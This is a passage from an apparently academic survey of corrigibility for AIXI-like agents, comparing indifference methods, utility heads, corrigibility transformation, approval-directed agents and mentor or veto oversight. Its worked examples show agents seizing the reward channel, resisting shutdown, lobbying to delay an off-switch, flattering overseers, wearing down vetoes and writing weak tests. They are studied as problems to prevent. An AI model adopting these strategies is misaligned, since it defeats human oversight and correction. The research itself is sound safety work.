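The test is worthwhile even without equal weights, provided the signal model has a weight above 0.8/9.8, or about 8 per cent. This threshold falls to 0.4 per cent with 1,000 steps left, and to about 4 in a million with a million steps left. To stop the million-step agent from testing, designers would need a prior that favours the judgement model by about 18 bits, and a longer-lived agent would need a larger bias.

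A short horizon has the opposite effect. With 50 steps or fewer, seizing the wire brings no more reward than honest work, even for an agent that is certain of the signal model. Cohen and colleagues examine this kind of myopia as a remedy, along with imitation learning and risk aversion, and have concerns about all of them. The obvious drawback of myopia is that the agent cannot carry out a plan whose benefits come after its horizon.

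The fourth premise matters a great deal. Suppose the supervisor catches the test with probability $q$ and then shuts the agent down for good, so it earns no further reward. The test is then worth $(1-q)\times 84.1$, which exceeds 80 only if $q$ is below about 5 per cent. With an unlimited horizon, the threshold rises only to 11 per cent. A modest chance of getting caught is therefore enough to deter this agent, as long as it cannot hide the test or win the conflict that follows.

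Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a related result, that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 desiderata in every environment of a certain kind. These environments contain a shutdown action, after which reward is always 0, and a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward. They also contain catastrophic states where the designers' reward function is mistakenly positive. The result holds because an agent that maximises discounted reward tampers whenever it can, and refuses to shut down whenever continuing has positive value.

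The result also covers history-based environments like AIXI's, but its factor-of-two condition does not fit AIXI well. AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the condition holds only if honest work yields less than 0.5 per step. Above that, tampering may still yield more total reward, depending on the horizon and how much reward the agent gives up to tamper, as in the example. Nayebi's agent also knows from the start what the tampering action does. The 2022 argument explains how an agent without this knowledge would acquire it.

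### Does reward become the agent's goal?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a trained agent does not aim at reward. In common forms of reinforcement learning, a training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to it, and the resulting network need not represent reward. A robot rewarded for fetching coffee may end up with aims that concern coffee. If it never forged a reward during training, training has not strengthened a habit of forging. It might even avoid the test, as a person may refuse a drug because they expect to like it and don't want to become someone who lives for it.

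If Turner is right, a trained network need not behave like AIXI, but that does not make AIXI itself any safer. AIXI's action rule contains the sum of future rewards and maximises it from the first step, so there is no training process that could give it some other aim.

The objection also doesn't remove the ambiguity for trained networks. If good coffee and high reward always coincided in training, we cannot tell from the training data which one the network learned to pursue. Turner's side needs a reason to expect that learning favours the coffee, which amounts to denying the third premise. The other side can answer that an agent that models its own reward process will often collect more reward than one that doesn't, so training may favour such an agent. As far as I can tell, both answers are plausible but neither is proven.

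Another objection is that designers use rewards to communicate what they want, so an agent that maximises the reward signal solves a different problem from theirs. On this view, the right model is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the person's objective, but only the person knows it. The machine treats what the person does, including any rewards they give, as evidence about that objective. Pure reward maximisers would be expected to ignore what the rewards are meant to communicate, because their problem doesn't require them to understand it. People also perceive one another's wishes only through their senses, and knowing this doesn't stop them from learning what others want.

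The assistance game avoids AIXI's objective, but the agent still needs a rule that connects what people do with what they want. "The person wants good work" and "the person wants a yes to be sent" may explain the same button presses equally well. Cohen and colleagues extend their argument to this case. Their critics reply that the extension assumes a very crude form of communication, and that it ranks hypotheses about the person's wishes by loose analogy with AIXI, even though AIXI does not solve an assistance game. I think this reply is fair, but someone still has to specify how a capable learner should rank those hypotheses.

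Critics also point out that developers usually pretrain a model on existing data and then reward it over limited episodes through a fairly secure channel. Developers have reason to keep doing this because it communicates what they want reasonably well. The worked example partly supports the critics' argument, since seizing the wire was not worthwhile over 50 steps. However, long tasks are also valuable, and agents trained continually over long horizons may come to resemble AIXI as they grow more capable, but this remains a conjecture.

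### Compensating the agent for a change of objective

One repair gives the agent an explicit reward function and makes it indifferent to a replacement. Stuart Armstrong sketched a version for AIXI. Let $r_t$ be the reward function in force at step $t$, which gives each observation a score between 0 and 1. An update rule $f$ sets the next one, $r_{t+1}=f(r_t,o_t)$, so an observation such as a button press can change the agent's objective. With a discount factor $\gamma$ per step, Armstrong defines two value functions:

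$$V(\pi,h_{<t},r_t)=\sum_{a_t}\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})\sum_{o_t}\xi(o_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\big[r_t(o_t)+\gamma V(\pi,h_{<t}a_to_t,r_t)\big]$$

$$W(\pi,h_{<t},r_t)=\sum_{a_t}\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})\sum_{o_t}\xi(o_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\big[r_t(o_t)+\gamma W(\pi,h_{<t}a_to_t,f(r_t,o_t))\big]$$

$V$ and $W$ differ only in the last argument. $V$ scores the whole future by the present reward function, as if no update would come. $W$ scores each step by the reward function in force at that step, so it gives the agent's true expected reward. An agent that maximises $W$ therefore has a reason to steer the updates towards reward functions that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong uses $V$ for the corrigible agent because an agent that maximises $V$ treats an update as neither good nor bad. After an update, the agent maximises $V$ with the new function.

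The drawback is that the agent wrongly plans as if it will serve $r_t$ forever, so it may start a long project the day before an update makes the project pointless. Armstrong removes this inconsistency with a compensatory reward, equal to the agent's expected reward under the old function minus its expected reward under the new one. If the agent expected 60 under the old function and expects 45 under the new one, it receives a one-time reward of 15 at the update, which keeps its total expected reward at 60.

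*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) studies a related design, based on counterfactual events, for an agent that should maximise $R_1$ if some event happens and $R_0$ if it doesn't. The paper proves that the agent maximises $R_1$ once the event is certain to happen whatever the agent does, and $R_0$ once the event is certain not to happen.

Compensation becomes harder when the agent's predictions can also change. AIXI is incomputable, so a real agent would use approximate probability estimators and replace them as it learned. In Armstrong's example, one estimator predicts a reward of 1 under the old reward function and 0 under the new one, so the agent receives a compensatory reward of 1 when the function is updated. Another estimator predicts 0 under both, so the agent receives no compensation. The choice of estimator doesn't affect the agent's ordinary rewards, but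 the agent gains by keeping whichever one gives it more compensation. Armstrong adds a second layer of compensatory rewards to cancel this gain. He finds that they stay bounded if $\gamma<0.5$, meaning that the agent gives more weight to the present step than to all later steps together. He offers no general proof of convergence and says that the arguments need checking.

Armstrong's construction gives the agent a reward function over observations and a rule for updating it. AIXI has neither, and receives its reward as a number from outside. The update rule also responds to an observation, not to an authorised person, so a forged button press works as well as a real one. Since $r_t$ scores observations, Armstrong's agent gains by controlling what it observes. It would let the designers replace its reward function, but until they did, it might still seize the wire.

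*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) develops the compensation idea into a safety layer and proves that it works in a detailed model. The running example is an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. At each step it can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric ones. A petrol car earns 2, but the public will eventually press a button to stop petrol car production, after which each petrol car earns −2. An electric car always earns 1. The agent can also build 9 petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

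Without lobbying, the public presses the button after step 6. Each step of delay lets the factory earn 20 instead of 10, while each step of lobbying means making one fewer petrol car, worth 2. Lobbying is therefore worthwhile if each step of it delays the press by more than about a fifth of a step. In Holtman's simulations, an agent that gains two steps of delay from each lobbying step keeps the button unpressed for the whole life of the factory.

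Designers could try to tune the rewards by hand. The agent stops lobbying if an electric car earns 2 after the press, but it lobbies for delay if the car earns 1 and for an earlier press if it earns 3. Designers would have to set the exact number before the agent starts, because the agent could lobby over any later choice. Holtman takes from Armstrong the idea that the agent should calculate the balancing credit itself at the moment of the press. In the undisturbed run, the remaining 19 steps would earn 380 from petrol cars or 190 from electric ones, so a credit of 190 makes the agent indifferent to the press, ignoring discounting.

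According to Holtman, the resulting agents satisfy all five of the 2015 desiderata and a sixth. The five include the one about successors, which the designs of Soares and colleagues failed to meet. The agents also have an incentive to protect key parts of the safety layer. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile" universes and exclude hostile ones, which may contain forces strong enough to break the layer. A later paper by Holtman describes an agent that provably satisfies all these desiderata but is still less corrigible than people would like.

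The proofs assume that the agent knows the probability of every next world state after every action. The agent never learns, and in the simulator it predicts outcomes by running a copy of the universe. AIXI would have to learn from its percepts what the button is, and could for a while believe that the button does nothing. It would then calculate the balancing credit from false predictions. The layer also obeys every press, even one caused by a falling rock. This is deliberate, because a system for telling rocks from people might fail in an emergency.

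### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi responds to the impossibility result by giving the agent five separate scores, or "utility heads", in place of one reward. The basic model is a single round of an off-switch game. The assistant can act at once, which disables the switch, or propose an action and wait, or shut itself off. If it waits, a person replies "on" or "off". The five heads, in order of priority, are:

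- deference, $U_1$, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or shutting off;
- switch access, $U_2$, which penalises any change in the assistant's estimate of the chance that the switch works;
- truthfulness, $U_3$, which is +1 if everything the assistant states is true and −1 otherwise;
- low impact, $U_4$, which runs from −1 to 0 and penalises changes to a set of side goals;
- the task, $U_5$, which lies between $-B$ and $B$.

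The assistant maximises $\sum_i\alpha_iU_i$ with weights $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\dots>\alpha_5>0$ that also satisfy

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\alpha_5 ,$$

where $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest impact penalty above zero. If $B$ and $|c_{\min}|$ are both 1, the weights 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 will do. Suppose a policy sometimes acts at once, and we change it to wait on those occasions. Deference rises by 2 × 8 = 16. In the worst case truthfulness falls by 8, low impact by 3 and the task by 2, which makes 13. Waiting therefore wins by at least 3 whatever else is at stake. Similar comparisons deal with lies and with needless impact. The first theorem concludes that every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum and only then pursues the task.

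Much of this conclusion follows from the definitions. The assistant waits because $U_1$ rewards waiting and has the largest weight. It obeys the reply because the round ends when the person replies "off", so the assistant has no later move it could use to resist. Deference also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the person always replies "on", a perfectly deferential assistant does harm every time.

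The second theorem allows for errors in planning and scoring. Let $\varepsilon$ be the planning error plus four times the largest error in the assistant's total score. The probability of failure is at most $\varepsilon$ times a constant that depends on the safety margins. For the weights above, the margins are 3, 3 and 1, so the constant is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 5/3. If the planning error is 0.01 and the largest scoring error is 0.005, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 and the probability of failure is at most 5 per cent.

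The third theorem extends the result to $T$ rounds and to subagents that inherit the five heads. With exact scores and perfect planning, the probability of failure is zero, but only if every margin exceeds $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the largest possible score in one round. Since no margin can reach $2B_{\max}$, this requires $\gamma<1/2$, the same limit Armstrong encountered. When the future counts for more than the present, a large enough later gain can outweigh any immediate penalty for disobedience. For higher $\gamma$, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but does not derive the resulting margins.

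The bound with errors also weakens quickly as the number of rounds $T$ grows, because it contains the factor $1+\gamma^{-1}+\dots+\gamma^{-(T-1)}$, which is about 73,000 for $\gamma=0.3$ and only 10 rounds. The theorem's separate guarantee of net benefit is even weaker, because it requires $g$, the worst expected task score in any safe round, to be at least $B$. No round can score above $B$, so the condition holds only if every safe round achieves the maximum, and in that case the formula permits no error.

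Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof takes an arbitrary program and builds an agent that idles while the program runs and misbehaves if it stops. An algorithm that could always predict the misbehaviour would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The result matters when owners want to check an agent that an attacker has modified. Proofs about particular designs, such as the three theorems above, are still possible.

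Nayebi argues that a checker can efficiently test safety over a fixed number of steps by simulation. However, the test in the proof accepts an agent if the estimated frequency of violations is below one quarter, while the definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be zero. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would therefore usually pass.

To use the five heads, designers must specify which world states have a working switch, which statements are true in each state and which side goals to protect. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print percepts, and they don't label anything as a switch. Nayebi proposes learning the heads from data, but the error theorems assume that the learned score is accurate on every possible history, including those in which the agent has tampered with its sensors. This assumption rules out the problem in the worked example, where two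 models agree on all the data and disagree only after tampering.

### Paying the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes the opposite approach to a refusal. The agent gets an explicit and free option to reject any update that comes through proper channels, and its reward then makes it choose not to use that option. Every action $a$ comes in two versions, $a_0$, which rejects updates, and $a_1$, which accepts them. Let $Q_G(s,a_0)$ be the long-run value, under the original goal $G$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and rejecting updates. The transformed reward is

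$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=1],\qquad \gamma_C=0 ,$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive bonus for accepting. The agent looks only one step ahead, but that step's reward already contains the long-run value of the action, so it can still carry out long plans.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a job and loses 2 if it first unplugs its off-switch. If a person would stop the job half the time, an ordinary agent that must accept shutdown expects 5 from working with the switch connected and 8 from unplugging it, so it unplugs it. If the agent could refuse shutdown without penalty, it would get 10 by working and refusing, and unplugging would only lose it 2. The transformed reward with $\delta=1$ gives 10 for working and refusing, 11 for working and accepting, and at most 9 for unplugging, so the agent leaves the switch connected and accepts the shutdown.

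Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible whenever the original goal places no intrinsic value on its own preservation. Until a proper signal arrives, an agent with the transformed goal also takes the same actions as one with the original goal, so it loses no performance. This second result assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to which goal it has. A further theorem shows that the agent cannot increase its reward by tampering with its own goal or beliefs, because it can receive the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. Another extends the design to successors, but it requires a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents, and every agent must be able to veto updates to all its descendants.

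Two experiments in small grid worlds tested the idea. In one, an agent had to cross two tiles that shut it down with 90 per cent probability. One tile gave a proper shutdown command and the other an improper one, and the agent could press a button to disable each tile. The results below are for 64 training runs per configuration, with only the proper tile active.

| Configuration | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the proper tile |
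|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 8% | 86% | 0% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 8% | 84% | 0% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9% | 83% | 0% |
| No ability to refuse | 2% | 0% | 80% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 92% | 0% | 0% |

When agents could not refuse commands, most of them disabled the tile so that no command would come. In the other experiment, agents picked fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit could trigger an update to a different policy. In the environment with the most fruit, the transformed agents accepted 98 per cent of the updates and the standard agents 5 per cent. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates accepted 96 per cent there, but they often ignored a ripe fruit next to them and went looking for an update. Hudson describes the results as preliminary and notes that nobody has yet shown that the method works with large language models.

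The transformation needs a reliable way to recognise a proper signal and a working refusal option, without which the agent cannot learn the value of refusing. Disrupting the signals must also leave the agent worse off, because the proof otherwise gives it no reason to avoid doing so. AIXI's framework includes none of these features. The state must also contain the agent's goal, but AIXI is separate from its environment and does not represent itself as something that people can modify.

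The transformation also does not repair a bad original goal. If the goal $G$ is to maximise the approval signal, then $Q_G$ is high for seizing the wire, and the transformed agent will seize it while remaining willing to accept an update. Hudson expects training to select against such errors in learning $G$, especially if developers switch between several goals. But training can select against a wrong goal only in cases where it leads to different results from the right one, and in the worked example no such case arises until the agent forges its first "yes".

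## Approval, demonstration and delegation: ways to consult a human

The designs that change an agent's objective all depend on something AIXI lacks, such as a labelled off-switch or a known reward function. Another approach leaves the objective unchanged and gives a person a say in the agent's actions. These designs differ in what the person supplies (a yes or no, a mark, or an action) and in what determines when the person supplies it. Both differences affect how much the agent learns from a query and how much opportunity it has to manipulate the answer.

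### Four channels

Let $h_{<t}$ be the history so far and $a$ an action that the agent proposes.

- With a veto, an approval oracle says yes to the proposal with probability $v(h_{<t},a)$. After a yes, the agent carries out $a$. After a no, it makes another proposal or falls back on a default action, such as standing still.
- With a score, the person gives the proposal a mark $s(h_{<t},a)$ between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected mark. Nothing blocks an action with a low mark if every alternative has a lower one.
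- A mentor takes over and chooses an action from the human policy $\pi_h(a\mid h_{<t})$. This policy depends only on the history, because the mentor sees no proposal. A query rule $q(h_{<t})$, equal to 0 or 1, determines whether the agent or the mentor acts.
- An explorer is a mentor whose turns come at random. At step $t$, with probability $\eta_t$, the person takes control for the next $H_t$ steps, whether or not the agent has any doubts.

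Some designs mix these channels. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a version of AIXI that receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers rewards as low as $-L$ possible, where $L$ is large. A mentor chooses the next action whenever the best value the agent can expect falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random for longer stretches, so that the agent can learn strategies it would not have tried. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast this with Human Intervention RL, an earlier design in which a human overseer blocks catastrophic actions until an AI overseer, trained on the human's interventions, can take over. Blocked actions also earn a negative reward, so that design combines a veto with a kind of score.

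A mentor's answer often reveals more than a yes or no. If exactly one of 1,000 actions is acceptable, a mentor reveals it in one query, while an agent with an approval oracle needs about 500 proposals on average to find it. But if 999 actions are acceptable and one is fatal, a veto is more informative. A mentor with a few favourite actions may never reveal which one is fatal, whereas a reliable approval oracle rejects it the first time the agent proposes it, before any harm is done.

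| Channel | What one answer reveals | What the agent can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Whether the person accepts this proposal | Which proposals the person sees, their wording, and how often a rejected plan comes back |
| Score | How good the person thinks this proposal is | The wording of proposals, and the person's future standards |
| Mentor | One action the person would take here | When the handover comes, and the situation the mentor inherits |
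| Explorer | A whole stretch of the person's behaviour | The situation the explorer inherits |

An agent can weaken a human's veto by proposing the same action repeatedly. If the person wrongly approves a harmful action one time in a hundred, and the errors are independent, an agent that proposes it 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approval. Designers can forbid repeats, but then the software has to recognise the same plan in different words.

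When an agent proposes an action, it also sends the person a message. According to *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, approaches that benefit from machine-to-human messages usually rely on a binary signal, with which the machine defers to a mentor or requests feedback. A one-bit signal leaves little room for persuasion, but a veto over anything complicated requires the agent to describe its plan. The same post warns that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose to communicate manipulatively.

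The agent has the least influence over an explorer, provided the designers fix the timetable in advance, but explorers have to do a lot of work. Ebtekar and Cohen's capability theorem uses $\eta_t=t^{-1/3}$ and $H_t=\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$, so the mentors' share of the steps tends to zero, but slowly. With $\gamma=0.99$, at step one million a mentor takes over after about 100 of the agent's own steps and stays for about 230, or 70 per cent of the time. At step one trillion the share is still about 4 per cent.

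### Approval now and approval later

The approval-directed agent that Christiano describes uses the score channel. It follows the rule

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[s(h_{<t},a)\big],$$

and it can do so without troubling the overseer at every step, because it works with a prediction of the mark. A small change to the rule produces a very different agent, which maximises the marks added up over time:

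$$a_t=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[s_t+s_{t+1}+\dots+s_m\mid h_{<t},a\big].$$

Suppose the overseer approves of an honest action with probability 0.95 now and, if the agent takes it, approves with the same probability at each of 20 later steps. A flattering action has an approval probability of only 0.90 now, because the overseer is slightly suspicious, but 1.0 at every later step, because the flattery works. The one-step rule compares 0.95 with 0.90 and picks the honest action. The summing rule compares 21 × 0.95 = 19.95 with 0.90 + 20 = 20.9 and picks flattery. Flattery loses 0.05 at the first step and gains 0.05 at each later step, so its sum is higher whenever there are at least two later steps.

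AIXI chooses each action for its immediate expected reward alone if the last step $m$ in its action rule equals the current step $t$. With approval as its reward and a longer horizon, AIXI maximizes the expected sum of approval over multiple steps.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can still do tasks that take time if its overseer looks ahead on its behalf, such as by rating an architect's sketch highly because of the building it would lead to. Google DeepMind's MONA (2025), short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", trains agents this way. For example, an agent that writes the tests for a program and then the program itself can gain by writing tests so weak that any program passes, if training rewards it for the final test results. MONA rewards the test-writing step only according to the overseer's opinion of the tests, so weak tests bring no later benefit.

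An approval-directed agent won't pursue a long plan whose merits the overseer cannot see, so it gives up some capability in return for the overseer's judgement. Hudson's transformed agent avoids this limit because its foresight comes from its original goal.

One-step choice removes the agent's motive to win the overseer over for later, but flattery can still work within the current step. If the flattering action had a probability of 0.97 today, the agent would choose it. The mark $s(h_{<t},a)$ depends on the history and the proposed action, so the overseer has to give it before the agent acts. If the overseer marks the result instead, an action that seizes the reward channel within a single step could get full marks.

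A search for the highest predicted mark also favours actions whose marks the agent overestimates. A commenter on Christiano's post raises this problem for estimates of utility in general. Suppose 10,000 proposals all deserve a mark of 0.7, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest predicted mark will be about 0.89. The overestimate is harmless in this example because the proposals are equally good, but errors tend to be largest for unfamiliar proposals, which may also be the most dangerous. The commenter suggests ranking options by a pessimistic estimate, and making it more pessimistic as the agent searches more options.

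### When asking is worthwhile

Now suppose that consultation is optional. An action is worth 1 to the agent if it is acceptable and −100 if it is not, a query costs 0.5, and the person always judges correctly. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the person would approve. The agent has three options:

- acting without asking, with an expected value of $p-100(1-p)$;
- asking first, with an expected value of $p-0.5$, because a no prevents the loss;
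- doing nothing, with a value of 0.

Asking beats acting if $100(1-p)>0.5$, which means $p<0.995$, and beats doing nothing if $p>0.5$. An agent that maximises expected value therefore asks only when its predicted approval $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.995. If a query reduces utility by $c$ and a bad action reduces it by $D$, the upper threshold is $1-c/D$. Lowering $c$ raises this threshold, but it stays below 1 as long as $c$ is positive. If the person catches only half of the bad actions, the upper threshold in this example falls from 0.995 to 0.99.

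Repeated approvals can raise $p$ above the threshold. Suppose the agent starts out considering every frequency from 0 to 1 equally likely for how often the person approves of a certain type of action. After $n$ approvals in a row, $p=(n+1)/(n+2)$. This equals 0.995 after 198 approvals, so the agent stops asking after the 199th. An agent that plans ahead may keep asking for longer, because the answers also help with later decisions, but that benefit shrinks as it learns.

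A compulsory veto doesn't avoid the problem. At $p=0.9999$, the agent still loses 0.5 on each query but prevents an expected loss of only 0.01, so it would give up as much as 0.49 per step to remove the requirement. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the general point that a veto is safe only insofar as the agent believes it has corrective value, either as information about its objective or as a correction of its own errors. Otherwise the agent has an incentive to make human overrides expensive, slow or uncertain, which can defeat a veto without abolishing it.

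The calculation also assumes that the agent's predictions are accurate. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines agents that replace an ideal Bayesian predictor with a learned approximation. The remaining errors may lie mostly in situations that were rare in the training data, and a planner tends to choose the branches where its model is too optimistic. If the deployed agent reaches some histories 100 times as often as the training policy did, the bound on its total prediction error can become 100 times larger.

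As a precaution, an agent can ask more often than the exact calculation requires. If its estimate of $p$ may be off by 0.003, it should ask whenever the estimate is below 0.998. Suwandi derives a similar conservative threshold for handing control to a mentor, so that the agent never skips a handover that the ideal predictor would have triggered. However, Suwandi also gives a counterexample in which an approximate agent makes the same deferral decisions as the ideal agent but lacks the ideal agent's guarantee of avoiding a given event.

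### Fully updated deference

The agent in the example stops asking once it has learned enough. MIRI calls the general problem fully updated deference. An agent that defers only because it is uncertain stops deferring once it is no longer uncertain. Yudkowsky debated the problem with Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022).

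In the article's example, an agent wants to give people what they want and has three equally likely theories: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off-switch. The agent concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. If getting it right is worth 1, a guess between the two remaining theories has an expected value of 0.5. If the agent lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want, so it should accept the shutdown if it expects the result to be worth more than 0.5 by its own standards. With thousands of theories left, a guess would be worth almost nothing, and even a slight overlap between the people's aims and the agent's would favour shutdown.

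MIRI's reply is that the agent has a better option. It can resist shutdown, keep studying people until it knows which theory is right, and then act on it. If resisting and studying cost 0.1 in total, this is worth 0.9, so shutdown is attractive only if people would achieve more than 0.9 by the agent's standards. The argument does not depend on paperclips. Let $\theta$ be a theory of what people want, $P(\theta)$ its probability, and $U_\theta(a)$ the value of action $a$ if the theory is true. Then

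$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\max_a U_\theta(a)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,U_\theta(a).$$

The left side is the value of learning the right theory before acting, and the right side is the value of acting now. People who choose from the same actions cannot achieve more than the left side either. The agent therefore has a reason to accept shutdown only if learning is incomplete or itself reduces value, or if people can do things the agent cannot.

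Russell objects that the agent in this story becomes certain of something false. A Bayesian agent should do this only if its prior gives the truth zero probability, which is a failure of realizability. He adds that a small error need not be a disaster. If the agent ends up with a utility function that yields 99.9 per cent of the value of the true one, people would probably still be much better off than on their own.

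Yudkowsky answers that the agent can stop exploring without being certain. It stops when it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, and it can foresee that moment and defend itself in advance. He also doubts that anyone can currently state a learning rule whose final estimate would come close to human values. The article concludes that the main question is whether the agent could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want. Yudkowsky also argues that, even if Russell is right about learning, a perfect learning rule would produce an agent that never needs correction, which is different from an agent that accepts it. Agents would stop deferring whether their final estimates were good or bad, and people could no longer correct the agents with bad estimates.

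Russell also challenges the option of refusing shutdown. In the off-switch game, an agent that is unsure what the person will decide does better to announce an action and wait than to carry it out at once. Continuing to observe is also an action, and people may object to it, for instance because the agent is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Russell's reply is good as long as the agent treats the objection as evidence that continuing is harmful. An agent that has already learned all it expects to learn may rely on its own estimate of the harm and dismiss the objection as a mistake.

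Christiano's approval-directed agent stops because it predicts that the overseer wants it to. Its deference doesn't rely on uncertainty, so learning more about the overseer should make it stop more reliably. Christiano warns that if an agent instead accepts correction only because this serves long-term values it shares with the overseer, a slight divergence in those values turns the two into adversaries, and he thinks assistance games have the same weakness. However, once an approval-directed agent can predict the overseer's answers, it doesn't need to ask. To keep a real veto, the overseer has to disapprove of acting without permission, and the agent has to predict the overseer's rating of "doing this without asking" separately from the rating of "doing this".

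Because Nayebi's agent ranks deference above its task, it waits for a reply even if it is certain what the reply will be. With the numbers above, it would keep losing 0.5 per query even when the answer was worth almost nothing to it. That loss may be justified to keep the person in control, but it directly reduces the agent's capability for as long as the agent runs.

*Corrigibility Via Thought-Process Deference* proposes an agent that doubts its own reasoning as well as its knowledge of what people want. The agent starts with a strong presumption that any line of thought is bad, and only human feedback through a fixed channel can overcome that presumption. If the agent came up with a plan to seize the channel, it would distrust the reasoning behind that plan too and send the plan for approval before acting.

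The post lists several unsolved problems. At first the agent also doubts its way of asking for feedback, so it asks how to ask, doubts that question too, and loops until people intervene by hand. A plan might also take effect inside the agent's thinking before the doubt sets in. The method also needs advanced tools for reading and editing the agent's internals. Even if it worked, the agent would by design grow more confident with each approval and stop asking about familiar kinds of reasoning, so the proposal only postpones the end of deference in those cases. In unfamiliar cases, the agent's doubts depend on a measure of similarity between thoughts, which the post does not specify.

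### Replacing the mentor with a veto

A universal prior provides more lasting uncertainty, because it always gives some weight to hypotheses in which the next unprecedented event leads to disaster. Ebtekar and Cohen use this to prove that if $L$ is large enough, their agent never causes a given event $E$ before a mentor does. The required $L$ grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program that recognises $E$. The handover is a fixed rule outside the part of the agent that maximises reward, so it happens even if the agent expects no benefit from asking. The optimiser plans as if the agent would never have to hand over control.

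No comparable theorem seems to exist for an approval oracle attached to a universal agent. AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI, plans to develop conservative agents that come closer to ideal corrigibility, but its announcement contains no result about vetoes. The closest theorems concern mentors, and only some of their conclusions apply to approval oracles.

Suppose we change Ebtekar and Cohen's agent so that when its expected value falls to −1 or below, it proposes an action to a person, who answers yes or no. After a no, the agent takes a default action. At all other times it acts alone. The proof that the optimiser does not cause $E$ by itself still applies, because it depends on the history at that moment and not on who chose the earlier actions. The bound on the expected number of handovers also holds for any policy, provided the true rewards are never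 negative. $E$ could happen for the first time only if the person approves an action that causes it or the default action causes it.

However, this version requires more of the person. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their mentor only needs to know one safe action, and does not have to recognise every catastrophic one. An approval oracle must recognise any catastrophic action proposed by an optimiser that has a poor model of the situation. Suppose one in a million of a mentor's own actions causes a disaster, while an approver misses one in a thousand disastrous proposals. If one proposal in a hundred is disastrous, the approver lets through one disaster per 100,000 proposals, ten times the mentor's rate.

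The default action must also be safe in every situation where the person might say no. Standing still may be safe for a warehouse robot but not for a car on a motorway. A competent mentor can choose a different action in each case.

The capability theorem does not carry over to an agent whose mentors can only approve or veto its proposals. Ebtekar and Cohen show that their agent eventually matches or outperforms its best mentor at almost all time steps, but the proof uses the random stretches in which mentors demonstrate their strategies. A yes or no doesn't show the agent a strategy, so the agent would need to discover good ones through its own proposals, and AIXI may stop exploring before it finds them.

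On the other hand, a veto could allow the agent to achieve things that no mentor can. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent treats good and bad novelties alike, so it cannot be the first to produce a result that requires more skill than its mentors have. An engineer who could not have designed a bridge may still be able to check and approve the design. The protection can also continue after the first approval, because the theorem covers later occurrences of $E$ if $L$ is larger than the minimum. With an $L$ 1,000 times the minimum, the agent would need a person's approval for each of the first 36 bridges of that kind, and might build the 37th without asking.

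## Irreversible mistakes and how many questions safety costs

An agent that looks for good strategies by itself has to try actions with unknown effects, some of which it may be unable to undo. Most theorems about reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming either that the agent can always get back to where it was or that somebody resets the world after each attempt. Neither assumption fits AIXI, which has a single run with no resets in a world that may contain traps. Hutter's pair of environments, where the first action leads either to full reward or to none forever, shows that no agent can avoid every trap without help. It is still an open question how much an agent can safely explore and how often it must ask a person instead.

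### What happens to an agent that explores enough

An agent can have a performance guarantee in a world with traps if it is judged only by what it can still achieve. Tor Lattimore and Hutter took this approach in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). They measure an agent's shortfall as how much more it could gain, from the present history onwards, by acting optimally. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class, this shortfall tends to zero with probability one, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over time tends to zero with probability one. A robot stuck at the bottom of a ravine therefore counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would improve its situation.

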